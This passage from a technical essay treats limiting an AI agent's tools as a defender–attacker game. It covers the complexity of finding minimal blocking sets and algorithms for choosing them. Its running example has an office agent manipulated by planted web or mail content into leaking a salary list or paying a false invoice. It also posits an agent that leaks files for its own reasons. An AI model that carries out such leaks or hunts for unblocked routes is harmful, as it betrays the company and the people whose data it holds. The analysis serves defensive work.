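| plans 1 and 2 | plan 3 | 3 | 0 |

Blocking only plan 1 lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the harm from 5 to 50. The myopic defender does this because plan 1 is the attack that occurs. In the office example, plan 1 could be emailing the salary list to a blackmailer, who would rather have it privately, and plan 2 could be publishing it. When the company finds the email in its logs and removes send_mail, the agent posts the list on a website instead.

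Trying restrictions one at a time doesn't reveal the answer either. Blocking only plan 1 increases the harm and blocking only plan 2 doesn't change it, but blocking both eliminates it. If each block causes a loss of 2 for the defender, the total loss from blocking both is 4, which is worth accepting to prevent harm of 5. If each causes a loss of 3, the total is 6, so the defender does best to block nothing and tolerate plan 1.

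Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found the same effect in a model of defence against terrorism. A defender divides resources between two assets, and the attacker strikes the one with the larger aᵢpᵢ, where aᵢ is the asset's value to the attacker and pᵢ is the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Spending on asset 1 lowers p₁, and at some point the attacker switches to asset 2. If losing asset 2 hurts the defender more, securing asset 1 further can leave the defender worse off. Bier concludes that a defender who cannot improve a poorly protected asset might do better to throw resources away than to spend them on an asset that is already highly secure. She adds that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defence is working.

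Her model does not allow perfect protection at any finite cost, so it has no equivalent of the table's last row. A defender restricting an agent can sometimes remove both plans outright, and then the paradox disappears.

*PRISM* cannot detect this kind of deflection. Its attacker maximises exactly what the defender minimises, and the paper weights all high-risk tools equally. Removing a tool can therefore only lower the blast radius, even if a real attacker then switches from a tool that does slight damage to one that does far more.

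Deflection can also help the defender. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that acts as the leader at every step of a task. It removes the tools that it predicts could lead to an unsafe state, and the agent picks whichever remaining tool best serves the user's request. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator access switches off a firewall to keep its connection. Without that tool, it configures specific ports and continues the task. The agent is not trying to do harm, so replanning leads it to a safe way of doing the job. A guard that refuses an action only after the agent has chosen it may end the task.

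If plans 1 and 2 were both worth 10 to the follower, the model could predict harm of 5 or of 50, so it needs a rule for breaking ties. The optimistic convention assumes that the follower picks whichever of its best responses is best for the leader, and the pessimistic convention assumes that it picks the one that is worst for the leader. Letchford and Vorobeychik point out that optimism makes sense for a leader who can randomise, because a tiny change in the probabilities would make the follower prefer the response the leader wants. Their defender imposes fixed restrictions and has no probabilities to adjust, so they consider pessimism more reasonable. The choice made almost no difference in their experiments.

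### Chance and hidden information

So far we have assumed that every step of a plan works, but real steps often fail, and planted instructions succeed only some of the time. A Markov decision process models this by giving the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The follower's plan becomes a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state. For example, the follower mails the list and, if the server rejects the message, publishes it. The follower chooses the policy that maximises its expected reward, so V becomes an expected value, but the defender's formula does not change.

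In Letchford and Vorobeychik's version, every action also has some chance of ending the process, which can represent the attacker getting caught. The drawback is that a system with n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ states, so twenty facts give more than a million. In *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs*, Panda and Vorobeychik use a more compact representation to handle larger problems.

The defender may also not know which attacker it faces. Letchford and Vorobeychik model this with several attacker types, each with its own probability, capabilities, costs and goals. Each type plays its best response, and the defender maximises its average outcome across the types. In the office example, one type could be a stranger and another an agent that leaks files for reasons of its own. With read_mail and fetch_web removed, only the second type can still cause a leak. If the company gives that type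 a probability of one in ten and a leak does harm of 50, the remaining expected harm is 5.

The defender may also know things that the attacker does not. *Shortest path network interdiction with asymmetric information* (2008) studies an evader and an interdictor with different levels of information. Vorobeychik and Pritchard point out that visible restrictions can signal what the defender knows.

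Say the company runs ten office agents and removes post_web from the two that handle merger documents. Anyone who can compare the tool lists knows which two to attack. This is an exception to the rule that removing options never helps a rational agent. The proof compared plans whose values the agent already knew, but here the attacker learns from the removal where the valuable documents are.

Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) analyses this dilemma for a defender with several sites. Spending more on a vulnerable site reduces the loss from an attack but may reveal the weakness to attackers. If extra spending protects a more vulnerable site no better than a less vulnerable one, secrecy generally matters more, and the defender allocates its resources the same way however vulnerable each site is. If extra spending protects the more vulnerable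 site better, the need to protect it may matter more than secrecy. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) interpret the uniform allocation as a form of secrecy. By analogy, the company should consider removing post_web from all ten agents or from none.

Bier's defender, by contrast, prefers to make its defences public. The two results are consistent because the attacker in her model already knows what each asset is worth to the defender and does not try to infer it from the defences. Publicity therefore only steers attacks away from protected assets. A company can safely announce that none of its agents can publish to the web, but should be more careful about announcing exceptions.

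Vorobeychik and Pritchard suggest that a defender might also use costly restrictions to deceive attackers, hinting at weaknesses that don't exist so that the attackers waste their effort. In the general problem, the attacker is unsure of the system's true state. They considered this the next important open problem in plan interdiction.

How much an agent sees depends on where the restriction sits. The model can see at once that a tool is missing, but it discovers a rule at the bank only when a payment fails. A stranger outside the company sees neither and must infer both from failed attempts. If neither side sees the other's choice, the game is simultaneous and the solution typically involves randomising, as it does for Černý and colleagues, whose route planner would otherwise be too predictable. For restrictions that stay in place for months, it seems better to assume they are visible, because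 a persistent attacker has time to find out what still works.

### The premises of the model

The basic game, with one follower whose goals the defender knows, rests on five premises:

1. The defender knows the actions. The model contains every action the agent can take, with its preconditions and effects. A missing one may be exactly the substitute that the agent turns to.
2. The defender knows the goals, including how much the agent values each one. Small errors can matter a great deal. If plan 2 were worth 10 to the agent and plan 1 only 8, doing nothing would lead to harm of 50, and blocking plan 2 alone would reduce it to 5.
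3. The agent gives its best response, so it always finds the most valuable plan left and carries it out. Extra tools could then never make it worse at a task, yet *PRISM* notes a few scenarios in which they did.
4. The agent sees the restrictions before it plans.
5. Enforcement is perfect. *PRISM* assumes outright that an agent cannot call a tool it was not granted, however an attacker manipulates it.

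A complete blocking set relies only on the first and last of these. If no harmful strategy remains, the agent's goals, planning ability and observations don't matter. A defender who leaves a harmful strategy open because blocking it would be too burdensome relies on all five.

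## How hard it is to find the smallest set

With seven tools and six harmful strategies, anyone can find the smallest blocking set by hand. A company that manages hundreds of permissions needs a program. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, establishes limits on what any program can do. These limits depend heavily on how the defender describes the harmful strategies. Some of them changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that settled two conjectures they had relied on.

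### Classes of problems

Complexity theorists mostly work with yes-or-no questions. The defender's question is whether there is a blocking set with at most k removals. The defender can find the size of the smallest set by asking this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes.

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. In this field, "easy" and "fast" usually refer to polynomial time.

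NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Suppose the defender has a list of supports, and a colleague proposes three tools to remove. A program can quickly confirm that every support on the list loses at least one tool, even if finding those three tools took a month. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

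Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. Nobody has proved that they differ in the 55 years since the question arose (Maier (2026), *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explains the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. By 28 November, there were still only rumours about P and NP themselves (Basu and Sabin (2026), *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

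For some problems, even a "yes" answer is hard to check. Suppose there are too many harmful strategies to list, and the defender has only a description of what the agent can do. The defender wants to know whether removing some set of tools would make every harmful strategy fail. If a colleague proposes three tools to remove, somebody still has to check that no harmful strategy works without them. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (Grüne and Wulf, 2023) describes the general form of this question: does some x exist such that, for all y, an easily checked property holds? Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Experts expect this level to be strictly larger than the first, which is NP, but if P and NP are equal, the whole hierarchy collapses into P.

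At this level, one harmful strategy that still works is enough to prove that a proposed set of restrictions fails, but nothing comparably short proves that a set succeeds. Problems like this, whose "no" answers are easy to check, form the class coNP.

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Planning belongs in this class because a plan can be exponentially longer than the description of the actions it uses.

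### From ordinary cuts to planning

The table shows how hard the defender's problem is for different descriptions of the harmful strategies. The middle column gives the difficulty of verifying one proposed set of removals, and the last column gives the difficulty of finding a small one.

| Description of the harmful strategies | Does this set block everything? | Is there a blocking set of at most k? |
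|---|---|---|
| Graph in which the defender can remove each edge separately | P | P |
| List of supports (hitting set) | P | NP-complete |
| Graph in which one tool labels many edges (label cut) | P | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Solutions of an NP-complete problem | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for many such problems |
| Plans of limited length | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Plans of any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

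Ordinary minimum cut is the only entry for which finding the smallest set is easy. Hitting set is NP-complete, and it stays hard even when every support contains just two tools. If each tool is drawn as a point and each two-tool support as a line between two points, a blocking set is a set of points that touches every line. Finding the smallest one is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Three of the office agent's supports contain just two tools, and together they form a chain from fetch_web to run_code to read_mail to pay_invoice. The smallest blocking set for this chain is easy to find by eye, but that is not true of a tangled graph with several hundred points.

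Label cut is at least as hard as hitting set. We can turn any list of supports into a graph with a separate route from start to goal for each support, where each route has one edge per tool, labeled with that tool. A set of labels cuts every route exactly when it hits every support, so a fast method for finding the smallest label cut would also find the smallest hitting set.

It is hard to get near the smallest label cut, too. An algorithm's approximation ratio is how many times larger than the optimum its answer can be in the worst case. Zhang gives the ratio that is out of reach for label cut on a graph with n vertices as

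2^((log n)^(1 − 1/(log log n)^c)), for any constant c below 1/2.

This expression eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n, although it stays below every fixed power of n, even n^0.01. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm can therefore guarantee an answer within ten times the optimum on every graph, or within a thousand times. (The formula describes growth as graphs get larger. It doesn't give a usable figure for a graph of any particular size.)

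The next entry concerns problems in which finding even one harmful strategy is NP-complete. Grüne and Wulf (2025), in *The Complexity of Blocking All Solutions*, define the defender's question as whether

∃ B ⊆ U, |B| ≤ k : ∀ S ∈ 𝒮 : B ∩ S ≠ ∅

where U is the set of elements that the defender may remove and 𝒮 is the set of all solutions of the underlying problem. This is the definition of a blocking set again, but the input now describes 𝒮 instead of listing its members. They proved that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for some twenty underlying problems, among them satisfiability, knapsack and finding a path that visits every point of a graph. Their 2023 paper had shown this for removals with different costs, and the later one shows that the problem is no easier when every removal counts the same.

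Standard optimisation solvers usually take an integer program, which is a list of linear constraints on variables, some or all of which must be whole numbers. Unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem has no integer program of polynomial size.

An agent's harmful strategies can be hard to find if one action can rule out another. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) builds on Bylander's 1994 result that deciding whether any plan exists is NP-complete even if every action has a single precondition and a single effect, as long as a precondition may require that something has *not* happened. The rule "The agent may send mail if it has not opened a private file" imposes such a precondition. Rules that depend on the agent's history block less useful work than removing actions outright, but they can make it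 much harder to verify that no harmful strategy remains.

In Stackelberg planning, a close relative of plan interdiction, the defender's moves change facts. For example, removing send_mail makes the fact "send_mail is available" false. Behnke and Steinmetz proved that the defender's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if plans are limited to polynomial length and PSPACE-complete if their length is unlimited.

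### Why short plans lead to the second level

The proof for short plans turns a Σ₂ᵖ-complete logic puzzle into a contest between defender and planner. The puzzle has two groups of true-or-false variables, the x's and the y's, and a formula that joins several AND-clauses with OR. The task is to decide whether some setting of the x's makes the formula true for every setting of the y's.

Behnke and Steinmetz let the defender set the x's and the planner set the y's. The planner's goal is to tick off every clause, and it can tick off a clause only when at least one of the clause's conditions is false. The formula is false when all its clauses are false, so the planner can reach its goal exactly when it can make the formula false.

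A formula with one x and one y shows how this works:

(x AND y) OR (x AND NOT y)

If the defender sets x to false, the planner ticks off both clauses at once and wins. If the defender sets x to true, the planner needs y to be false to tick off the left clause and true to tick off the right one. It can set y only once, so it fails. The defender can therefore win by setting x to true, and the answer to the puzzle is yes.

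The same contest can be set up with removals. "x is true" and "x is false" become two resources the planner could use, and the defender removes one of them. (Extra actions in the construction keep the defender from winning by leaving an x unset.) Every puzzle of this type converts quickly into a planning problem, so a fast algorithm for choosing the defender's moves would solve every such puzzle quickly.

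The defender's problem is one level harder than planning when plans are short, but in the same class as planning when they can be long. This is because a program can reuse memory but not time. It can try one set of restrictions, solve the planning problem under it, wipe the memory and try the next. This may take an extremely long time, but it needs little more memory than solving a single planning problem. Being in the same class doesn't make the two problems interchangeable in practice. Behnke and Steinmetz point out that, unless NP equals Σ₂ᵖ, any compact translation of the defender's problem into an ordinary planning problem must sometimes produce exponentially longer plans.

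### Making a harm expensive

A defender who can't accept the restrictions needed to block a harm may settle for making it take more time or resources. Choosing restrictions for this more modest aim is generally harder computationally than choosing restrictions that block the harm.

Behnke and Steinmetz's results cover a class of planning problems that resembles the AND/OR graphs used earlier for steps with several preconditions. Every action has one effect, and its preconditions only require things to be true. Deciding whether the planner can reach its goal is in P, but deciding whether it can do so within a given budget is NP-complete. The defender's problem is NP-complete if the goal has to become unreachable, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if reaching the goal only has to cost the planner more than a certain amount.

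The same pattern appears in graphs. Suppose a monitor needs time to react, so the company wants every route to a leak to take at least ten steps. The length-bounded cut problem is to remove as few edges as possible so that no path from start to goal is shorter than a limit l, which is ten here. Shortest-path interdiction, which Israeli and Wood's formula covers, instead fixes the number of removals and maximises the length of the shortest remaining path. Both problems are NP-hard, apart from special cases such as very small limits in undirected graphs, whereas minimum cut, which removes all paths, is easy.

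*Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* (Lee, 2016) showed that no fast algorithm can approximate length-bounded cut or shortest-path interdiction within any constant factor. Earlier work had ruled out only ratios below 1.1377 for length-bounded cut and below 2 for shortest-path interdiction. For any constant c, it remains hard even to find a solution that uses at most c times the minimum number of removals and leaves a shortest path at least 1/c times the required length. For length-bounded cuts that remove vertices, the unavoidable approximation factor grows in proportion to the length bound l, so requiring longer delays makes the guarantee worse.

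These theorems came with a condition. Lee had to assume the Unique Games Conjecture, which in 2016 was unproved and which many experts doubted.

### The Unique Games Conjecture is now a theorem

A Unique Games problem consists of a graph and a fixed set of values. Each vertex gets one value, and each edge carries a rule that matches every value at one end with exactly one value at the other. If some assignment satisfies all the rules, finding it is easy: choose a value for one vertex and follow the rules outward, and if that leads to a contradiction, try another value. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot put forward in 2002, concerns problems in which a small share of the rules must fail. For every η above zero, it states, there is a number of values for which it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

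- some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − η of the rules;
- no assignment satisfies more than a fraction η.

With η at 1%, the task is to tell cases where at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied together from cases where at most 1% can. Satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026).

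OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as finding a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the proof. Results that assumed the conjecture now need only the assumption that P and NP differ, provided they used it in a form that the proof covers.

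According to the abstract reproduced in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof shows that for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to Unique Games problems with a fixed set of values. If the answer to the 3-SAT problem is yes, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules in the resulting Unique Games problem, and if it is no, every assignment satisfies at most a fraction δ. Setting ε = δ = η gives the conjecture as stated above.

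Lee's reduction starts from a version of the Unique Games Conjecture that looks stronger than the original. In the favourable case, it requires an assignment that satisfies *every* rule touching all but a small fraction of the vertices on one side of the graph. Khot and Regev introduced this version in 2008 and proved it equivalent to the original. Lee's theorems on length-bounded cut and shortest-path interdiction therefore follow from the original conjecture if P and NP differ. Another theorem in the paper, about containing a fire that spreads through a network, also assumes that the graph is well connected in a particular way, and Lee did not know whether that form of the conjecture was equivalent to the usual one.

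Khot and Regev used their version to prove a bound on blocking sets. If every support contains k tools, no fast algorithm can guarantee a blocking set within k − 0.01 times the smallest possible size, or within any other fixed ratio below k. This bound too now assumes only that P and NP are different. For k = 2, the vertex cover case, OpenAI's collection also contains a direct proof that doesn't use Unique Games. A very simple algorithm achieves a ratio of k, so the bound is tight. It is also mild compared with the one for label cut. With supports of three tools, the simple algorithm removes at most three times as many tools as necessary.

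### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if P and NP differ, but NP-hardness leaves open how slow the best algorithm must be. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a more specific assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true, where the formula joins clauses of three variables (or their negations) with AND. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

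Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains OpenAI's refutation. The new algorithm handles formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. Anthropic published its own paper soon after. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

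Theorists had derived many lower bounds from the hypothesis, including some on choosing a small set from a large one. Trying every set of k elements out of n takes roughly n^k steps. For finding a clique (k points of a graph that are all connected to each other), the hypothesis implied that nothing fundamentally better was possible. That argument and similar ones about blocking sets no longer work. The bounds now lack a proof, but they may still be true, as Fortnow stresses, and nobody has found the faster algorithms that would contradict them. The new method also doesn't speed up NP problems in general. For example, it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating a tour into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

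This will not give a defender faster software. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. With a million variables and base-2 logarithms, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97, so the exponent would shrink by only 3% even if the hidden constant were 1.

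The entries in the table of problem classes, Lee's theorems, and the bound of Khot and Regev do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Whether the worst case matters

An engineer might reasonably object that these hardness results concern only worst cases. NP-hardness implies that, if P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but those inputs need not resemble a real office, where companies don't arrange their tools to encode logic puzzles. Integer programming solvers have often been very successful on NP-complete problems, as Grüne and Wulf acknowledge.

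For small agents the objection is plainly right, because a program can simply try everything. Each permission is either removed or kept, so n permissions give 2ⁿ possible sets:

| Permissions | Possible sets | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | about a tenth of a millisecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 37 million years |

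The coding assistant with the broad GitHub token had roughly 40 tools, which is near the limit for listing every combination. Even the office agent, with only seven tools, has 70 permissions if the company controls ten addresses, folders or suppliers separately for each tool. A platform with thousands of tools is far beyond the limit.

Listing every set is wasteful if each harmful strategy needs only a few tools. Suppose each needs at most four, and the defender is willing to remove at most three. The defender picks any harmful strategy that is still open and must remove at least one of its tools, which gives at most four options. For each option, the defender picks another strategy that is still open and does the same. Three rounds produce at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 branches, however many tools the platform has, and if a blocking set of three or fewer tools exists, one of the branches finds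 it.

For the office agent, with two removals allowed, the search might start with the harmful strategy {read_mail, pay_invoice}. Removing read_mail leaves {fetch_web, run_code} open, and then removing fetch_web blocks every harmful strategy. The other three branches fail, so checking four of the 21 possible pairs is enough to show that no other pair works.

This condition concerns the number of different tools in a strategy, not the number of steps. It is often realistic, since an agent might take fifty steps to copy a database out through the mail server and use only three tools. Research on label cuts suggests that the condition is also important. Zhang cites a result by Fellows and colleagues that label cut probably has no efficient algorithm of this kind, even when the answer contains few labels and the graph is long and thin. If path length is also limited, an efficient algorithm exists.

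Finer permissions also undermine the method by increasing the number of removals needed. If each removal becomes ten, as when blocking a leak means withdrawing ten separate addresses, three removals become thirty. With supports of size four, the limit on the number of branches then rises from 4³ = 64 to 4³⁰, about 10¹⁸. A defender can avoid this by searching over whole tools first, then narrowing the restrictions only on the tools that turn out to matter, but may miss a less restrictive combination of narrow removals.

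The objection is weaker for problems at the second level. Grüne and Wulf mention a problem from voting theory that Kurz and Napel set as a public challenge to the optimisation community. Its input is very small, yet it was still unsolved when Grüne and Wulf wrote. One unsolved example doesn't show that second-level problems are usually intractable, but the long record of success with NP-complete problems doesn't automatically carry over to them.

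### Choosing and checking

The defender must choose a set of removals and check that no harmful strategy survives it. If the defender has a complete list of supports, checking takes one pass through the list, and only choosing is hard. When plans have limited length, checking is already hard, and having to choose as well makes the problem one complexity level harder. When plans can be any length, checking accounts for all of the difficulty. Behnke and Steinmetz prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard using a case where the defender has no moves, so the only question is whether the planner can succeed.

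Real agents are closer to the cases where checking is hard, because the defender has no complete list of harmful strategies. A planner, model checker or team of testers has to search for a strategy that is still open. If each search takes ten minutes, checking all 1,048,576 sets for a twenty-tool agent would take about 20 years. The branching method needs at most 85 searches (one before any removal, then 4, 16 and 64), or about 14 hours. It can therefore finish overnight, as long as supports are small and a few removals are enough.

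Those 85 searches are useful only if each one finds a harmful strategy whenever one exists. Anybody can verify a strategy that a search finds. But when a search finds nothing, the defender cannot tell whether the removals block every harmful strategy or the search missed one, unless the method covers every possibility in the model. For an agent with a few dozen tools, checking a set of removals is therefore harder than choosing one. Choosing becomes harder only when the defender has a reliable list of supports and hundreds of separate permissions to weigh against each other.

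## Algorithms for choosing restrictions

The defender can alternate between choosing restrictions and checking them. The defender keeps a list of the harmful strategies found so far, computes the smallest set of restrictions that blocks them all, and then searches for a harmful strategy that still works. The search can use a planner, a model checker, or a red-teaming system that attacks the agent to expose its weaknesses. If it finds a strategy, the defender adds it to the list and computes a new set. Operations researchers call this constraint generation, because each strategy on the list adds a constraint to the optimisation problem that at least one of the strategy's tools must be removed.

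The method is exact, but every round requires solving a hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Faster algorithms may remove more than necessary, though several have a limit on how much more.

### Constraint generation

For the office agent, the defender can start with an empty list:

| Round | Smallest set that blocks the known strategies | Strategy the search finds still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | remove nothing | {read_mail, read_files, send_mail} |
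| 2 | {send_mail} | {fetch_web, read_files, post_web} |
| 3 | {read_files} | {fetch_web, run_code} |
| 4 | {read_files, run_code} | {read_mail, pay_invoice} |
| 5 | {read_mail, fetch_web} | none |

In rounds 2 and 4, several sets tie for smallest, and the table shows one of them. The defender ran five searches and saw only four of the six strategies, but the final set also blocks the other two.

Blocking all the strategies can't take fewer removals than blocking some of them, so the size of each set in the middle column is a lower bound on the size of the final answer. By round 4 the defender knows that no single removal will be enough, even though the current set doesn't yet block every strategy. If time runs out when the bound has reached five and a quicker method has found a blocking set of seven, the defender knows that set has at most two more removals than necessary.

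The last search proves that a set blocks every harmful strategy only if the strategy finder is complete, meaning that it finds a strategy whenever one exists. If the finder had missed the false invoice in round 4, the defender would have stopped with {read_files, run_code}, which is the right number of removals but the wrong tools. A stranger could still have gotten the agent to pay an invoice, although the lower bound of two would have been correct. A finder can also report a strategy that would fail in practice, in which case the defender may remove too much and the bound may be too high.

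The loop must end because each set hits every support already on the list, so a search can never return the same support twice. If each harmful strategy needs at most four tools and some set of three removals blocks them all, a later, stronger form of Béla Bollobás's theorem on pairs of sets limits the loop to 35 strategies and 36 searches, compared with up to 85 searches for the branching method.

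Letchford and Vorobeychik use the same loop for plan interdiction, in which the defender may leave some harmful strategies open. An integer program chooses the restrictions and predicts the attacker's reply, based on the plans found so far. This version needs a stronger finder, a planner that computes the attacker's best plan under those restrictions. If the attacker values that plan more than the predicted one, the loop adds it to the list and repeats. If not, the prediction was right and the restrictions are optimal.

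Finding the best plan in every round is slow and usually unnecessary, because any plan that beats the prediction is worth adding. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore use a fast heuristic planner that sometimes misses the best plan. When it finds no plan that beats the prediction, an exact planner has to check whether one exists, but this is often necessary only once, at the end. A company could divide the work similarly, using quick red-teaming in most rounds and an exhaustive model checker in the last.

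### Greedy choice

The greedy algorithm removes one tool at a time, always the tool that appears in the most strategies still open. In the office example, fetch_web, read_mail and read_files each appear in three of the six, so the first step is a tie. If the defender starts with fetch_web, read_mail appears in all three remaining strategies, and two removals are enough. If the defender starts with read_files, these remain:

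- {read_mail, run_code}
- {fetch_web, run_code}
- {read_mail, pay_invoice}

No tool appears in all three, so the defender needs two more removals and ends with three.

The defender can sometimes fix this by going back over the removed tools and restoring any that didn't need to be removed. For example, if the defender has removed read_files, read_mail and fetch_web, read_files can be restored. If the third removal was run_code instead, every removal is necessary. The set of removed tools is then minimal, but it contains one more tool than the smallest possible set.

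There is a limit to how badly greedy choice can do. Suppose some b removals block all m strategies. At every step, those b tools together still hit every open strategy, so at least one of them hits at least 1/b of the open strategies. The greedy choice hits at least as many. After t steps, the number of open strategies is therefore at most

m(1 − 1/b)ᵗ ≤ m e^(−t/b),

which falls below one once t exceeds b ln m. The approximation ratio is thus roughly the natural logarithm of the number of strategies. With a thousand strategies, greedy choice removes at most about seven times as many tools as necessary.

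The defender can also replace the exact hitting set step in the constraint generation loop with greedy choice. This makes each round fast, and a complete strategy finder still proves that the final set blocks every harmful strategy. But the intermediate sets may not be the smallest possible, so their sizes are no longer lower bounds on the number of restrictions needed.

### Removing fractions of tools

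Another approach is to pretend that the defender can remove part of a tool. Let xₜ be the fraction of tool t that the defender removes, from 0 to 1. The task becomes a linear program, which software can solve quickly:

minimise Σₜ xₜ, subject to Σ_{t ∈ Sᵢ} xₜ ≥ 1 for every support Sᵢ.

To turn the fractions into whole removals, the defender removes every tool whose fraction is at least 1/k, where k is the size of the largest support. This blocks every strategy because each support has at most k tools and their fractions add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/k or more. Rounding a removed tool's fraction up to 1 multiplies it by at most k, so the defender removes at most k times the linear program's total. That total is at most the size of the smallest blocking set, because the program also allows whole removals. The approximation ratio is therefore k.

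In the office example, the linear program returns the exact answer. The supports {fetch_web, run_code} and {read_mail, pay_invoice} have no tool in common, so the total is at least 2, and the only way to reach 2 is to remove all of fetch_web and all of read_mail. The program does worse when any two of three tools are enough to cause a harm. It then removes half of each tool, for a total of 1.5, and rounding removes all three, although removing two would be enough. The total of 1.5 is still a lower bound, so removing one tool is not enough.

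Which guarantee is better depends on the number of strategies and how many tools each one needs. For a thousand strategies that need three tools each, rounding has a ratio of 3 and greedy choice a ratio of about 7. For twenty strategies that need ten tools each, greedy choice has the better guarantee, at about 3. Both methods are fast, so a defender can run both and keep the smaller set.

Linear programming works less well when the strategies are paths through a graph and the tools are labels on its edges. Zhang and Tang (2019) studied two linear programs for this problem in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps*. The integrality gap is the largest possible ratio of the true optimum to the linear program's optimal value.

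The simpler program adds up the fractions over the edges of each path. It is easy to solve because a standard shortest-path algorithm can check its constraints. However, it counts a label again for every edge that carries it. If all fifty steps of a harmful strategy use run_code, the program can satisfy the constraint by removing only a fiftieth of run_code. On a graph with m edges, its total can be m times lower than the smallest number of restrictions actually needed.

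The stronger program counts each label once per path, as the hitting set program does. Its gap can still reach nearly the cube root of m, and the proof needs an elaborate random construction in which the paths carry many different labels. The program is also harder to solve because checking its constraints is NP-hard, as Zhang notes. If the proof of an algorithm's guarantee compares its answer only with the total from one of these programs, the guaranteed ratio can't be better than that program's gap.

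### Short paths first, then a cut

The label cut algorithm with the best known approximation guarantee in terms of the number of vertices has two stages. It first removes all the labels on each short path, which removes few unnecessary labels because the path is short. Once only long paths remain, a small cut must exist, so the algorithm computes an ordinary minimum cut, although a minimum cut ignores that edges share labels.

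Let n be the number of vertices, OPT the smallest number of labels that separates start from goal, and D = n^(2/3) / OPT^(1/3).

1. While some path from start to goal has at most D edges, take a shortest one and remove every label on it, along with all other edges that carry those labels.
2. When every remaining path is longer than D, find a minimum cut and remove the labels on its edges.

The paths found in the first stage share no labels, because the stage removes each path's labels before finding the next path. Every solution must remove at least one label from each of these paths, so there are at most OPT of them. Each has at most D labels, so the first stage removes at most D × OPT labels.

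For the second stage, we can group the vertices into layers by their distance from the start. More than D layers share n vertices, so at least one pair of neighbouring layers contains at most 2n/D vertices in total. If there is at most one edge from any vertex to another, at most (n/D)² edges lead from the first of these layers to the second. Every path to the goal must use one of those edges, so they form a cut, and the minimum cut is no larger.

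Raising D increases the number of labels the first stage could remove and reduces the number the second could. The chosen value makes both limits equal to n^(2/3) × OPT^(2/3), so the total is at most 2n^(2/3) / OPT^(1/3) times the optimum, which is of order n^(2/3) at worst. The defender doesn't know OPT in advance, but can run the algorithm once for each possible value and keep the smallest result.

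(Zhang bounds the second stage differently, by counting paths that share no edge. The layers come from Zhang's algorithm for labels of different weights, where the difficulty is that a weight has to act as a length in the first stage and as a capacity in the second. With unit weights the two agree, so the algorithm rounds the weights and replaces a label of weight w with w labels of weight one.)

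For the office agent's three leaks, the first stage might pick the path that uses fetch_web, read_files and send_mail and remove all three, although removing read_files alone would block every leak. Restoring send_mail and then fetch_web leaves only read_files removed.

For most agents, the n^(2/3) guarantee has little value. It allows a blocking set up to 100 times the minimum size for a graph with 1,000 states, and up to 10,000 times for one with a million. If an agent has 40 tools, removing all of them gives a blocking set at most 40 times the minimum size. The guarantee is informative only when the number of separate permissions is much greater than n^(2/3). For an agent with a few dozen tools and a huge number of states, constraint generation is the better choice.

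### Tests on planning problems and simulated networks

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested their exact method on 20 problems from the 2006 International Planning Competition. The smallest had 46 attacker actions and one goal, and the largest had 490 actions and 27 goals. Each restriction removed one action and had a cost of 1. The defender could remove any action except some artificial ones. The defender lost exactly as much from each goal as the attacker gained.

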